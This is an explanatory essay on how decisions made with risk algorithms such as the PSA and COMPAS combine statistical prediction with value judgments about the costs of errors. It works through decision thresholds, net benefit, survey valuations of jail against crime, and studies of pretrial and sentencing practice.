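# Prediction and Value Judgment in Decisions Made with Risk Algorithms

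## How does predicting a risk differ from deciding what to do about it?

A risk algorithm is a statistical procedure that uses recorded facts about a person to estimate how likely an outcome is, such as a defendant missing a court date, a mass on a scan being cancer, or a new employee doing badly in the job. Courts, hospitals, banks and employers use these estimates when they decide whom to release, treat, lend to or hire. The estimate can be factually right or wrong, but to make the decision, someone also has to judge how bad each possible mistake would be and how much of a burden the person affected should have to bear.

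A pretrial case shows the difference. In New Mexico, judges in most districts see the results of a tool called the Public Safety Assessment. *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment* (Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg, 2025) analysed 10,872 felony cases in two of the state's judicial districts. Among released defendants, 8% of those in the lowest category for new criminal activity had a new arrest or charge before their case ended, compared with about 40% of those in the highest. A prosecutor might want to keep a man in that highest category in jail until trial. Two judges could read the same file and both accept that his chance of a new arrest or charge is about 40%.

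Suppose two judges agree that a defendant has a four-in-ten chance of committing another crime if released. One would release him under supervision because most people with his score do not reoffend, and he could lose his job and home if he spent months in jail for something he will probably not do. The other would hold him because she is unwilling to impose that risk on a potential victim. Better data on reoffending would not resolve their disagreement, since they already agree on the risk.

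The law narrows this dispute but doesn't settle it. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), a project that helps American courts use the PSA, states in *The Public Safety Assessment* (2021) that the law allows a court deciding on pretrial detention to pursue only two goals, appearance in court and public safety. APPR also cites the Supreme Court's principle that liberty before trial is the norm and detention a limited exception. Neither rule specifies how probable a new arrest must be before a court may detain someone.

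### The vocabulary

A *risk score* is an algorithm's estimate of how likely a stated outcome is for one person, expressed as a probability or a band of points. A score is *calibrated* if its probabilities match what happens, so that about 20% of the people who score 20% go on to have the outcome. Calibration matters to anyone weighing a probability against something else. Yet according to *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk algorithms and judges, very few validation studies of criminal justice tools report it.

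A *false positive* is acting against a risk when the outcome would not have occurred, as when a judge jails someone who would have kept out of trouble. A *false negative* is failing to act when the outcome does occur. The probability above which a decision-maker acts is the *decision threshold*, and moving it trades one error for the other. A judge who lowers the threshold from 45% to 20% will jail more people needlessly and release fewer who are later arrested. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the choice of threshold normative, not empirical, and describe differences between strict and lenient judges in the same way. Strict judges accept more false positives to avoid false negatives, and lenient judges do the reverse.

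The *payoff* of an action is how good or bad its result is, counting everything the decision-maker cares about. A *value judgment* is a judgment about how much harms, benefits, rights or fairness matter, not how likely they are. Many tools come with a *recommendation*, which is a suggested action that somebody attached to the score. An *override* is a human decision that departs from the recommendation.

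### Two stages

In a simple picture, a decision has two stages. A person or an algorithm estimates the risk, and then a person weighs it against everything else at stake and chooses an action. Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz (2023), in *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers*, object that much of the literature on algorithmic fairness treats the two stages as one, as though each prediction led to one fixed decision. They give lending as a counterexample. A bank considers the probability of repayment, the interest rate and its own business strategy, so two banks with the same prediction can rightly treat the same applicant differently. They add that the person who builds the model and the person who decides often work in different departments or even different companies. The modeller aims for accuracy, while the decision-maker wants good results by some other measure.

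The economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019) describe the second stage more exactly in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*. They start from the textbook theory of choice under uncertainty, in which a decision-maker picks an action x without knowing the state of the world θ and receives a payoff u(x, θ). A prediction supplies a signal s, which the decision-maker uses to refine the probabilities of the different states. The decision-maker then picks the x with the highest expected payoff given s. Textbooks normally treat u as known. Agrawal and colleagues ask how people learn it, and they reserve the word "judgment" for the process of determining payoffs, which takes time and effort.

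Their example is a bank deciding whether to approve a credit card transaction. If the bank knew whether the transaction was legitimate or fraudulent, it would need to know only which action is better in each case, which is to approve a legitimate transaction and refuse a fraudulent one. When it is uncertain, it also needs to know how much better. It has to assign a number to the loss from refusing an honest customer and to the loss from paying a thief, because the choice now depends on their relative size.

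Agrawal and colleagues' basic model shows how prediction and judgment depend on each other. A safe action yields S in every state. A risky action yields either R, which is more than S, or r, which is less. Before exercising any judgment, the decision-maker knows only that the risky action has a probability v of yielding R in each state. Suppose S is 6, R is 10, r is 0 and v is one half. The risky action is then worth 5 on average in every state, so she chooses the safe one, and even a perfect forecast of the state would not change her mind. Suppose she then works out that the risky action yields 10 in state one and 0 in state two. A forecast that gives state one an 80% chance now makes the risky action worth 8 on average, so she should take it. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that prediction and judgment are complements, so long as judgment is not too difficult.

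In a later paper, *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) separate two kinds of judgment. "Opportunity judgment" is the ability to recognise where a process could start or improve, and "payoff judgment" is the ability to know which action to take in a given state. In their model, tools that enhance mental abilities always complement opportunity judgment but do not necessarily complement payoff judgment, which is the kind a judge or a doctor needs when reading a risk score. So better algorithms need not make the human part of such decisions more valuable.

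The 2019 account assumes, somewhat questionably, that only humans can exercise judgment and that judgment is a different kind of task from prediction. But working out a payoff partly involves prediction. It requires estimating facts such as how many honest customers close their accounts after a refusal, or how many defendants lose their jobs after a week in jail. The value judgment is deciding how much a lost job should count against a prevented theft once those facts are known. The economists' "judgment" therefore includes both prediction and value judgment, and a person could be good at one and poor at the other.

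### Two tools: the PSA and COMPAS

The Laura and John Arnold Foundation (now Arnold Ventures) developed the PSA in 2013 from about 750,000 cases in roughly 300 American jurisdictions. APPR's *How the PSA Works* lists nine factors, all about age, the current charge, criminal history and past failures to appear. The tool uses these to produce two scores from 1 to 6, one for failure to appear and one for new arrest, and a flag for new violent arrest.

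The tool's scores are simple enough to calculate by hand, although the rules for using it forbid this. *Evidence to Move Forward* (Lovins and Magnuson, 2026), a validation study for Multnomah County, Oregon, lists the points. To predict failure to appear, the tool adds 1 point for a pending charge, 1 for any prior conviction, 1 for a missed hearing more than two years ago, and either 2 for one missed hearing in the past two years or 4 for two or more. A woman with a pending charge, a prior conviction and one recent missed hearing has 4 of 7 possible points, which puts her in group 4 of 6.

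The recommendation for group 4 comes from a matrix, not from that tally. Each jurisdiction writes its own matrix, which pairs combinations of scores with conditions of release. In Multnomah County, the conditions range from no reporting to weekly phone calls and perhaps a monthly visit. Judges there use the scores to help decide how closely to monitor someone they have already decided to release, not whether to release them. CJA's *Updating the Data* (2026), by contrast, describes an eight-factor New York City assessment whose final score guides a recommendation about release.

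Bernalillo County, New Mexico, changed a recommendation based on its risk tool without changing the tool's predictions. The riskiest cells of the county's matrix used to be labeled "Detain or Release with Maximum Conditions". *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment* (Severson and Ferguson, 2024) found that 17.8% of the 22,387 cases it examined fell in those cells. In April 2023, the courts replaced the label with the name of the highest supervision level, reasoning that the tool was never meant to recommend detention. The scores and supervision levels stayed the same.

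COMPAS, which Northpointe (now Equivant) first developed in 1998, is larger and more opaque. It uses criminal history and a questionnaire that covers topics such as work, housing, drug use, and friends and associates. Northpointe's *Measurement and Treatment Implications of COMPAS Core Scales* (2009) reports that the tool's failure-to-appear scale is based largely on earlier failures to appear, general criminal involvement and unstable housing. Agencies use COMPAS for placement, supervision and treatment planning.

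A COMPAS score ranks a person against a comparison group. The company's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012) explains that a score of 4 puts a person above roughly 30% of the group and below 60% of it. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. The guide warns that a low rank within a very violent comparison group does not necessarily mean a low risk of violence. A judge who sees an 8 therefore knows that the defendant looks riskier than most offenders, but needs further data to learn how often people with that score reoffend, and the judge has to weigh that frequency when deciding what to do.

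Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the PSA as apparently a rounded logistic regression and COMPAS as close to a linear regression, so neither resembles the AI systems that now write software and prove theorems. The usual measure of accuracy for risk tools is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen person who had the outcome scored higher than a randomly chosen person who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin flip, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a range of 0.64 to 0.73 for six pretrial tools, including the PSA and COMPAS. APPR reports local results for the PSA from 0.55 to 0.68, with the lowest for missed court dates in Harris County, Texas.

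An AUC of 0.70 means that the tool puts about three pairs in ten in the wrong order. The AUC does not measure calibration, since halving every probability would leave the ranking, and so the AUC, unchanged. In the New Mexico data, 90% of released defendants in the lowest failure-to-appear category came to court, as did 48.5% of those in the highest. If scores could sort people into near-certain groups, judges with different values would rarely disagree about what to do. Because these scores cannot, even the extreme categories contain many people for whom the decision depends on which mistake the judge considers worse.

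### Three cases

Pretrial release is the best-studied setting, but other decisions also involve both a prediction and a value judgment. Agrawal and colleagues give a medical example in which a machine estimates from a scan that a mass in the liver has a 66.6% chance of being benign, a 33.3% chance of being malignant and a 0.1% chance of not being real. Someone must still judge the value of doing a biopsy, and of doing nothing, in each of those three cases. Similarly, a company that scores job applicants on predicted performance must still decide whom to shortlist.

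| Case | Outcome at risk | Acting against the risk | False positive | False negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrial release | Missed court date or new arrest | Detaining the defendant | Jailing someone who would have complied | Releasing someone who misses court or is arrested again |
| Biopsy | The mass is malignant | Doing the biopsy | An invasive procedure on a benign mass | Leaving a cancer in place |
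| Hiring shortlist | The applicant would do badly in the job | Leaving the applicant off the list | Turning away someone who would have done well | Shortlisting and hiring someone who does badly |

The cases differ in who bears the errors. A patient faces both a needless procedure and a missed cancer, and can be asked which is worse. A defendant bears the harm of a false positive, while a stranger may bear the harm of a false negative. In hiring, the applicant loses from a mistaken rejection and the firm loses from a bad hire. The cases also differ in whether anyone later learns if the prediction was right. A biopsy shows whether the mass was malignant, but no one can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released, or how a rejected applicant would have performed if hired.

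### What a person might add

A human decision-maker can add information to a score. Lovins and Magnuson caution that the PSA describes patterns in groups and does not give the probability for a single person. The 40% in the opening case is a frequency among released people with similar records, and a judge may know something about this man that sets him apart from them. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write the tool's prediction as f(X), a function of recorded facts X, and the judge's as g(X, U, ε), where U stands for relevant facts that the tool lacks, such as signs of remorse or a gang tattoo, and ε for noise, such as the judge's fatigue. Whether the judge predicts better than the tool depends on how much U helps, how much ε hurts, and how well the judge combines the information.

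A person may also contribute value judgments, as the two New Mexico judges did. These affect what to do about the probability but don't change the probability itself. Another possible contribution is responsibility for the choice. Scantamburlo and colleagues hold the decision-maker responsible for the consequences of a decision and the modeller responsible for the quality of the prediction. The decision-maker's responsibility need not change any outcome, since a judge who follows every recommendation still has to answer for each order.

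Information and value judgments both alter outcomes, but an observer can't easily tell which was responsible. A judge who jails a man when the matrix suggests release may think his risk is higher than the score implies. Or she may accept the score but mind a false negative more than the matrix's designers did. She signs the same order either way, and she may not be sure of her own reason, given the evidence Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite that judges' ideology can distort how they assess the facts. People often defend human control over risk algorithms on the ground that humans supply the values. That defence holds only if value judgments account for a real share of the changes people make, beyond those that come from extra information or mistaken predictions.

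## How do the costs of errors turn a probability into a decision?

A decision-maker who has judged how bad each kind of error is relative to the other can calculate the decision threshold. Suppose a judge must decide whether to jail a man until trial. Let p be the probability that he will commit a crime if she releases him, and suppose for now that only errors have costs. Jailing him when he would not have committed a crime is a false positive, with cost C_FP. Releasing him when he goes on to commit one is a false negative, with cost C_FN.

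If she jails him, she makes a mistake only if he would have kept out of trouble, so her expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. If she releases him, it is p × C_FN. Jail has the lower expected cost when p × C_FN exceeds (1 − p) × C_FP, which rearranges to:

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The probability threshold for jailing a defendant depends only on the ratio of the two errors' costs. If the errors are equally bad, the judge should jail him when the probability is above 50%. If a false negative is four times as bad as a false positive, the threshold is 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. If it is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10%.

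The formula can also be used in reverse, to infer from a decision how a judge weighs the two errors, even if the judge has never thought about a ratio. A judge who would jail the New Mexico defendant with a 40% chance of a new arrest or charge is acting as if a false negative were at least 1.5 times as bad as a false positive, while a colleague who would release him is acting as if it were at most 1.5 times as bad.

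### Counting the harm to everyone in jail

The formula above counts no harm from jailing a man who would have committed a crime, because it treats that as a correct decision. But he can lose his job and home in jail just as an innocent man can. Suppose instead that jail does harm D to everyone the judge detains, and that a crime does harm H. Detaining a man then does harm D for certain, and releasing him does harm p × H on average, so the judge should detain him when p is greater than D/H. If a crime is four times as bad as a spell in jail, the threshold is 25%, compared with 20% under the earlier formula.

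Both calculations assume that jail prevents all the harm. It may prevent only half, for instance because some people commit the same crimes when they get out a few months later. Detention then costs D plus half of p × H, and the threshold doubles to 50%. The threshold also doubles if supervision in the community would prevent half the crimes at negligible cost, because jail is then needed to prevent only the other half.

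The table shows the costs in each version, counting the harm of a spell in jail as 1 and of a crime as 4.

| Assumption | Jailed, would have offended | Jailed, would not have offended | Released, offends | Released, does not offend | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only errors cost anything | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 20% |
| Jail harms everyone in it | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 25% |
| Jail harms everyone and averts half the harm of crime | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 50% |

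A judge would jail a man with a 22% risk under the first row but release him under the second. She would jail a man with a 40% risk under the first two rows but release him under the third. Choosing between the second and third rows is mostly a factual question, which a study of what detention prevents could help answer. The choice between the first and second rows depends on a value judgment about whether the suffering of someone who would have offended counts. A person who gives it half the weight of an innocent person's suffering would set the threshold at about 22%. Anyone who evaluates a risk tool only by its false positives and false negatives has adopted the first row, perhaps without noticing.

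The law professors Stevenson and Mayson (2022), in *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, argue that American law requires the second approach. On their reading, detention must avert more harm than it inflicts. Because the law forbids punishment before trial, they argue, a court may not discount the harm to the person in jail. They admit that in some circumstances it seems unjust to give an arrestee's welfare the same weight as that of a person he has been credibly accused of threatening.

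### The treatment threshold in medicine

Doctors have used the same reasoning for half a century. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*, a study of malaria care in rural Burkina Faso, traces it to a 1975 paper by Pauker and Kassirer in the New England Journal of Medicine. They asked how probable a disease must be before a doctor should treat it, if no further test is available. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, give their answer as:

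treatment threshold = 1 / (1 + benefit/harm)

The benefit is how much treatment helps a patient who has the disease, and the harm is how much it hurts a patient who does not. The formula covers all three rows of the jail table. In the second row, jailing someone who would have offended reduces the cost from 4 to 1, a benefit of 3, and jailing someone who would not have offended does a harm of 1. The threshold is therefore 1/(1 + 3), or 25%.

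The probability threshold for acting can be very low or very high. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives the example of malaria, which can kill quickly, so doctors may treat it even when it is not very probable. Chemotherapy is so toxic that doctors want to be nearly certain of the diagnosis before giving it to a patient with a suspicious lung lesion.

Djulbegovic and colleagues argue that the 1975 formula does not suit a common type of decision, in which the doctor knows the patient's condition and the risk is of a future event that treatment might prevent. Someone who has had a blood clot in a leg, for example, may have another. Using the new clot both to define the disease and to measure the harm of leaving it untreated would count it twice. The threshold they derive for these cases is the harm of the treatment divided by the share of events it prevents.

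Suppose a blood thinner prevents 80% of new clots and causes a serious bleed in 4% of the people who take it. If a bleed is as bad as a clot, a patient should take the drug when her risk of another clot is above 0.04/0.8, or 5%. Djulbegovic and colleagues multiply this threshold by how bad the patient considers a bleed relative to a clot. A patient who thinks a bleed is twice as bad has a threshold of 10%, and one who thinks it is half as bad has a threshold of 2.5%. All three patients should take the drug if their risk is 15%, which many guidelines call intermediate. At 3%, which the guidelines call low, only the patient who minds bleeding least should take it. Djulbegovic and colleagues note that it is unclear how the guidelines' writers calculated the cut-offs for these risk categories.

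Pretrial detention is more like prescribing the blood thinner than treating an uncertain disease, because a pretrial score predicts the event that the court wants to prevent, and everyone detained bears the harm of detention. The threshold is again the harm of acting, measured relative to the harm of the event, divided by the share of events that acting prevents.

Djulbegovic and colleagues say that doctors haven't widely used the threshold model because its thresholds have seemed implausibly far from the ones doctors apply in practice. They suspect that this gap is partly due to people using the wrong formula and leaving out patients' values. The doctors' own thresholds could also be wrong, and we can't tell from the mismatch alone which explanation is correct.

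### Net benefit and decision curves

The threshold can also help to choose between prediction tools. In 2006, the statisticians Vickers and Elkin proposed *decision curve analysis*, which scores a tool by its *net benefit*. For a decision threshold t, this is:

net benefit = true positives − false positives × t/(1 − t)

A true positive here is a treated patient who has the disease. The factor t/(1 − t) is the harm of a needless treatment divided by the harm of a missed case. A doctor who does a biopsy whenever the risk of cancer is above 20% considers one missed cancer as bad as four needless biopsies, so each needless biopsy offsets a quarter of the benefit of finding one cancer. If her threshold is 10%, each needless biopsy offsets a ninth.

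In an invented example, 150 of 1,000 patients have cancer, and a doctor has two risk scores, A and B. The table shows how many cancers she would find and how many needless biopsies she would do under each policy, along with the net benefit per 1,000 patients.

| Policy | Cancers found / needless biopsies at 20% | Net benefit at 20% | Cancers found / needless biopsies at 10% | Net benefit at 10% |
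|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biopsy nobody | 0 / 0 | 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 |
| Biopsy everyone | 150 / 850 | −62.5 | 150 / 850 | 55.6 |
| Follow score A | 110 / 160 | 70 | 135 / 360 | 95 |
| Follow score B | 120 / 240 | 60 | 142 / 378 | 100 |

At a threshold of 20%, doing a biopsy on everyone is worse than doing none. At a threshold of 10%, it is better than doing none but worse than using either score. Score A is better for a doctor with a 20% threshold, and score B is better for a doctor with a 10% threshold. The AUC, the usual measure of accuracy, is not enough to decide which score to buy because it does not account for how bad each error is.

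A *decision curve* plots net benefit against the threshold, over the range of thresholds that reasonable doctors and patients might choose. If one score has the highest net benefit across that whole range, a hospital can adopt it without deciding how bad a missed cancer is. If the curves cross, as they do for A and B, the hospital has to make that value judgment before choosing a score.

### Asking people how bad jail is

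The costs in these examples are invented. Real ones are hard to find for pretrial detention because the law doesn't specify how much added safety justifies a given loss of liberty. In *United States v. Salerno* (1987), the Supreme Court accepted detention when the government's interest in safety outweighs the individual's interest in liberty. According to Penn Law's summary of their article, Stevenson and Mayson know of no statute or court that has stated a standard of risk as a numerical probability over a defined period.

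Stevenson and Mayson tried to measure the exchange rate with a survey that asked respondents to compare jail directly with being the victim of a crime, a method they call *relative harm valuation*. Economists often value a harm by asking people how much they would pay to avoid it, but those answers depend on how rich people are.

Stevenson described the survey on UVA Law's *Common Law* podcast (S4 Ep 7). Respondents first listed what would be hard about being in jail and about being a crime victim, to make both experiences vivid. They then made a series of choices, such as whether they would rather spend a month in jail or be the victim of a burglary. If they chose jail, the survey lengthened the term, for instance to a year. Finally, they said how much time in jail would be as bad as the crime. The survey covered burglary, robbery and serious assault.

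The survey questions were all about the respondent's own time in jail and victimisation. Stevenson explained that if they had been about "George" going to jail and "Maria" being burgled, people would have assumed that George had done something bad and cared less about his suffering.

The median respondent considered a day in jail as bad as a burglary, three days as bad as a robbery, and a month as bad as an aggravated assault. Mayson and Stevenson report in their article for The Appeal, *Virtually No One is Dangerous Enough to Justify Jail*, that nearly a third of respondents said they or a loved one had been in jail or prison, and another third said they or a loved one had been a crime victim. The medians in both groups were almost identical to the overall medians.

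By these medians, a month in jail is as bad as one serious assault, so D/H is 1. Jailing someone for a month to prevent one assault then does as much good as harm only if he is certain to commit it. Two weeks in jail is about half as bad, so it might be justified for someone with a 50% chance of committing a serious assault in those two weeks.

No existing tool identifies people who are anywhere near that dangerous. Stevenson and Mayson compare their results with *Validation of the COMPAS Risk Assessment Classification Instrument* (Blomberg, Bales and colleagues, 2010), which followed people released from jail before trial. Of the 578 people COMPAS rated at high risk of violence, police rearrested 2.5% for a violent offence within a month. A court would therefore have to jail forty such people for a month each to prevent one violent offence. If that offence is as bad as a serious assault,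 the median respondent would say the jailing does forty times as much harm as it prevents. To justify it, a court would have to give a detainee's suffering no more than a fortieth of the weight it gives a victim's.

The figure of forty is imprecise because it is based on only 14 or 15 arrests in a group of 578 people (2.5%). With so few arrests, the true monthly rate could plausibly be from about 1.5% to 4%, which would mean jailing between about 25 and 65 people to prevent one offence. The study reports the one-month differences between risk levels as statistically significant in its text but as not significant in a note to its table. Arrests also miss crimes that the police never solve. But even if the true rate of violent offending were four times the arrest rate, a court would need to jail ten people for a month to prevent one offence.

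Longer detention would not reduce the jail time needed to prevent one violent rearrest. Blomberg and colleagues found that police rearrested 12.5% of the high-risk group for a violent offence within a year. A court would have to jail eight people for a year each, or 96 months in all, to prevent one of them from being rearrested for a violent offence. Holding people for only the first month requires 40 months of jail to prevent one such rearrest.

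### How far the survey can be trusted

The medians hide a wide spread of answers. Carter (2021), in *Visualizing Relative Harm and Detention*, a blog post, reproduces the distribution.

| Percentile of respondents | Jail time as bad as a burglary | As bad as a robbery | As bad as a serious assault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 day |
| 25th | 5 hours | 6 hours | 5 days |
| 50th | 1 day | 3 days | 1 month |
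| 75th | 1 week | 2 weeks | 6 months |
| 90th | 2 months | 1 month | 3.5 years |

Someone at the 75th percentile considers six months in jail as bad as a serious assault. If the harm of jail is proportional to its length, that person's threshold for a month in jail is one in six, or about 17%, far above 2.5%. At the 90th percentile, where three and a half years is as bad as an assault, the threshold falls to 2.4%. So about one respondent in ten gave an answer that would justify jailing the whole COMPAS high-risk group for a month. Those extreme answers look noisy, though, because the 90th-percentile figure is higher for burglary than for robbery, the more serious crime.

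Stevenson and Mayson left out murder, rape and domestic violence. They point out that it makes little sense to ask how long someone would stay in jail to avoid being murdered, since almost everyone would accept a lifetime. A court that fears a killing therefore can't use the medians directly, although it could adapt the method by making an assumption about how much worse a murder is than an assault. A murder is also much less likely than a violent offence of any kind.

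The survey measures only the harm to the person in jail and the direct victim. In Inquest's *Choosing Freedom*, Stevenson, Mayson, and fellow legal scholars Jane Bambauer and Andrea Roth acknowledge that this leaves out effects on families and communities, and that people may not imagine jail or a crime accurately. Stevenson and Mayson expect indirect harms and fiscal costs on both sides and doubt that including them would change their main result. This seems plausible for the forty-to-one comparison, but less so for a case close to the threshold.

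To judge whether sentences are proportionate, Bambauer and Roth (2021) asked people how much prison time they would endure to avoid being a victim of various crimes. Their results also suggested that courts routinely impose sentences far more harmful than the crimes. But they found that women were more willing than men to suffer a physical attack to avoid prison, whereas Stevenson and Mayson found no significant difference by gender.

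Because respondents imagine themselves in both positions, the first-person questions also give the detainee's suffering and the victim's the same weight, which is a moral judgment. Stevenson and Mayson defend that judgment on legal grounds, but the survey can't show that it is right. Someone who believes that an arrested person has a weaker claim to protection could accept every answer in the survey and still set a lower threshold.

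### What Kentucky gained and lost by releasing people

A score gives the probability of an outcome if a court releases someone, but the court also needs to know how much detention would reduce that risk. Albright (2025), in *No Money Bail, No Problems?*, estimates this for a program that Kentucky phased in between 2013 and 2017. The program automatically released people arrested for certain non-violent, non-sexual misdemeanors, such as shoplifting or driving without a licence, if their combined PSA score was below 8 on a scale of 2 to 12. Judges had previously set bail in these cases and released only about 20% of the defendants without a financial condition.

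Albright compared eligible and ineligible defendants in the same counties, before and after the program began. The method assumes that the two groups' outcomes would have moved in parallel without the program, as they had before it began. The program cut the time that eligible defendants spent in jail by about 42% and raised the share who missed a court date by 3.3 percentage points, from 10.7%. Over a year, that is about 9,300 fewer days in jail and 360 more missed court dates, or about 26 fewer days in jail for each additional missed date.

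A supporter of the program has to believe that 26 days in jail, spread over many people, are worse than one missed court date. Albright's cost figures make this easier to accept. A day in jail costs Kentucky about $36 and a minor court hearing about $560, so 26 days cost around $930. The savings exceed the cost of a repeat hearing even without counting the harm to the people in jail.

The estimates for new crimes are much less certain. The program raised rearrests by an estimated 0.7 percentage points, but the confidence interval runs from a small decrease to an increase of 1.7 points. If the central estimates are correct, Albright calculates, the program spared defendants 118 days in jail for each additional rearrest and 273 days for each additional violent rearrest. A jail stay of 273 days is about as bad as nine serious assaults, according to the median answer in Stevenson and Mayson's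 survey. Albright cautions that voters may weigh the two harms differently from survey respondents, because many voters don't expect themselves or anyone close to them to go to jail.

These results apply to people arrested for minor offences, most of whom already left jail within a day, so a judge could not use them to decide what to do with someone facing a robbery charge. They also combine two effects, since bail can prevent missed court dates both by keeping people in jail and by giving those who pay a financial reason to return. Albright concludes that the financial incentive probably explains part of the change. If so, a court that attributed the whole effect to detention would overstate how many missed court dates jail prevents.

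### When probability and values separate cleanly

A judge can leave the probability to a tool and set the threshold herself only if the score is calibrated. Suppose her threshold for jailing someone is a 25% risk, and the tool reports 30% for a group of whom only 15% would reoffend. She will jail all of them, though by her own values she should release them, and reflecting on those values wouldn't reveal the mistake. She also can't compare a ranking, such as a COMPAS score, directly with 25%.

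The score must also predict the same outcome that the judge is weighing, over the same period. In the study by Blomberg and colleagues, police rearrested 13.2% of people at high risk of reoffending within a month, and 61% within a year, counting arrests for any offence. A judge who weighs a month in jail against a serious assault needs the probability of a violent offence within that month, which was 2.5% even in the group at highest risk of violence. Using the 13.2% instead would make detention look about five times as worthwhile as it is. The 40% in the New Mexico case could justify detention if it referred to serious assaults, but probably not if it referred to shoplifting.

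To turn a probability into a decision, someone must be able to state how harmful each kind of error is, at least as a ratio. Judges can say what threshold they use, but it may not match the threshold implied by the harms they would name if asked. Some considerations may not fit into a ratio, such as a rule of proportionality that forbids jailing anyone on a trivial charge, whatever the risk.

The payoffs also have to be independent of the probability. A judge who cares less about a man's months in jail because his score is high has counted his risk twice, once in p and again in D. Stevenson suspects that this happens in practice. On the podcast, Stevenson suggested that courts detain so many people for seemingly small benefits because the system treats detainees as less worthy, partly due to the risk they pose.

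## What do decision-makers weigh that a risk score leaves out?

A score that predicts new arrests doesn't measure how a decision would affect the defendant's children, and one that predicts cancer doesn't measure how much the patient dreads surgery. *Omitted payoffs* like these affect the decision, whether or not they should, but are not part of the outcome the algorithm predicts. Some are drawbacks or benefits that a decision-maker can weigh against the risk. Others are limits that rule out an action, or a reason for it, however high the risk is.

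### Costs and limits

A harm that the risk score leaves out changes the decision threshold. Suppose a judge normally detains people whose risk is above 25%. If a defendant is the only parent of two small children, she might think that jailing him does 50% more harm than usual, which would raise her threshold for him to 37.5%. Similarly, a patient who dreads surgery has a higher threshold for having an operation. A benefit that the score leaves out can justify taking a bigger risk. A manager who has never hired from a certain college might shortlist someone from there partly to learn how its graduates do in the job, even if an applicant of a more familiar type scores slightly better.

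No probability is high enough to override a limit, so a limit has no threshold. The legal scholar Norval Morris proposed a limit for sentencing, as part of a theory that *Assessing Risk* describes as the most influential hybrid theory of punishment. Under this theory, a court may not impose a longer sentence than the offender deserves, and it may consider the risk of reoffending only when choosing a sentence within that maximum. If a theft deserves at most a year in prison, the court may not add a second year even if the thief is certain to steal again. This is one form of *proportionality*, the requirement that a burden on a person be no greater than its purpose, or the person's conduct, justifies.

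Other limits apply to the reasons a decision can be based on. *A Jurisprudence of Risk Assessment* (Monahan, 2006) describes the Texas murder trial of Victor Saldano, in which an expert told the jury that Saldano's Hispanic ethnicity was a sign of future dangerousness. The jury sentenced him to death. When Saldano took the case to the US Supreme Court, Texas conceded that the use of race had seriously undermined the fairness of the proceedings, and its legislature later barred such evidence. The objection to using race would apply even if the expert's statistics had been correct.

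In ordinary cases, a judge who treats desert as a limit doesn't need the risk score to decide on the second year, whereas a judge who weighs desert against risk has to ask how risky the thief is first. One could argue that a limit is only a consideration with very great weight, since few people would insist on Morris's maximum if one more week in prison were certain to prevent a massacre.

### Why a hospital hearing can use facts that a sentencing court cannot

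Monahan, a professor at the University of Virginia School of Law, argues that the purpose of a legal decision determines which risk factors a court may use. Criminal punishment depends on blame for what someone has done, so he thinks a court should use only risk factors that reflect the extent or seriousness of the defendant's past crimes, even if it also wants to prevent crime. A court could use a criminal record, because it bears on both blame and risk, but not the fact that a defendant is young or male, however well that predicts violence.

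Civil commitment is the power to hold people with a serious mental disorder in hospital, typically because they are dangerous to themselves or others. It is based on what they may do in future, not on blame. Monahan concludes that a court may therefore use any factor that validly predicts violence, except race or ethnicity, which the constitutional guarantee of equal protection rules out. He extends this to laws that confine some sex offenders after their prison terms, if that confinement really is civil, as the Supreme Court has twice held. On this view, a court could count a man's youth as a reason to keep him in hospital, but not as a reason to lengthen his prison sentence.

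The argument depends on the premise that blame governs every part of a sentence. Morris's theory is more permissive. If two thieves both deserve up to a year in prison, it allows a court to imprison only the younger one because he is more likely to steal again. His punishment is no harsher than he deserves, but he can fairly complain that someone who did the same thing went home. Anyone persuaded by that complaint believes that sentences should be equal for equal conduct, as well as no harsher than deserved.

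### What Virginia's judges did with a sentencing score

Virginia gave its judges a score that counted age heavily. The state abolished parole in 1994 and, to free prison beds for violent offenders, set a goal of diverting 25% of nonviolent offenders from jail or prison. In July 2002, courts statewide began using a tool that predicts whether someone will be convicted of another felony within three years of returning to the community. It covers people convicted of drug, theft or fraud offences who have no violent convictions and for whom the state's sentencing guidelines recommend jail or prison. If the score is below a cutoff, a ticked box on the judge's worksheet recommends an alternative punishment, such as probation, but the judge can ignore the recommendation.

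*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) first tested whether recommending that a defendant be diverted from jail or prison affected the sentence. It compared defendants who scored just below the cutoff for a recommendation with otherwise very similar defendants who scored just above it. Those just below it were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But judges diverted only 44% of the defendants who were recommended for diversion, and they also diverted 16% of those who were not. Most of these cases ended in guilty pleas, often after a deal, so prosecutors exercised some of this discretion.

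Being under 30 adds 13 points to the Virginia score, while five or more earlier spells of adult incarceration add only 9. But among defendants with the same score and the same recommended sentence under the guidelines, judges were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to divert those under 23. This was true whether or not the tool rated the young defendants low-risk.

Other traits also predicted departures. In their *Online Appendix* (2023), Stevenson and Doleac compare the sentences of people with the same score, guideline sentence and judge.

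| Trait | Approximate difference in sentence length |
|---|---|
| Under 23 | 23% shorter |
| Female | 12% shorter |
| Married | 7% shorter |
| Unemployed | 7% shorter |
| Black | 12% longer |

Stevenson and Doleac suggest that judges felt mercy towards the young, towards women who might have to leave their children, and towards people who sold drugs or stole because they were poor. These motives are plausible, but the sentencing records don't contain the judges' reasons. Distinguishing such values from mistaken predictions is a separate statistical problem.

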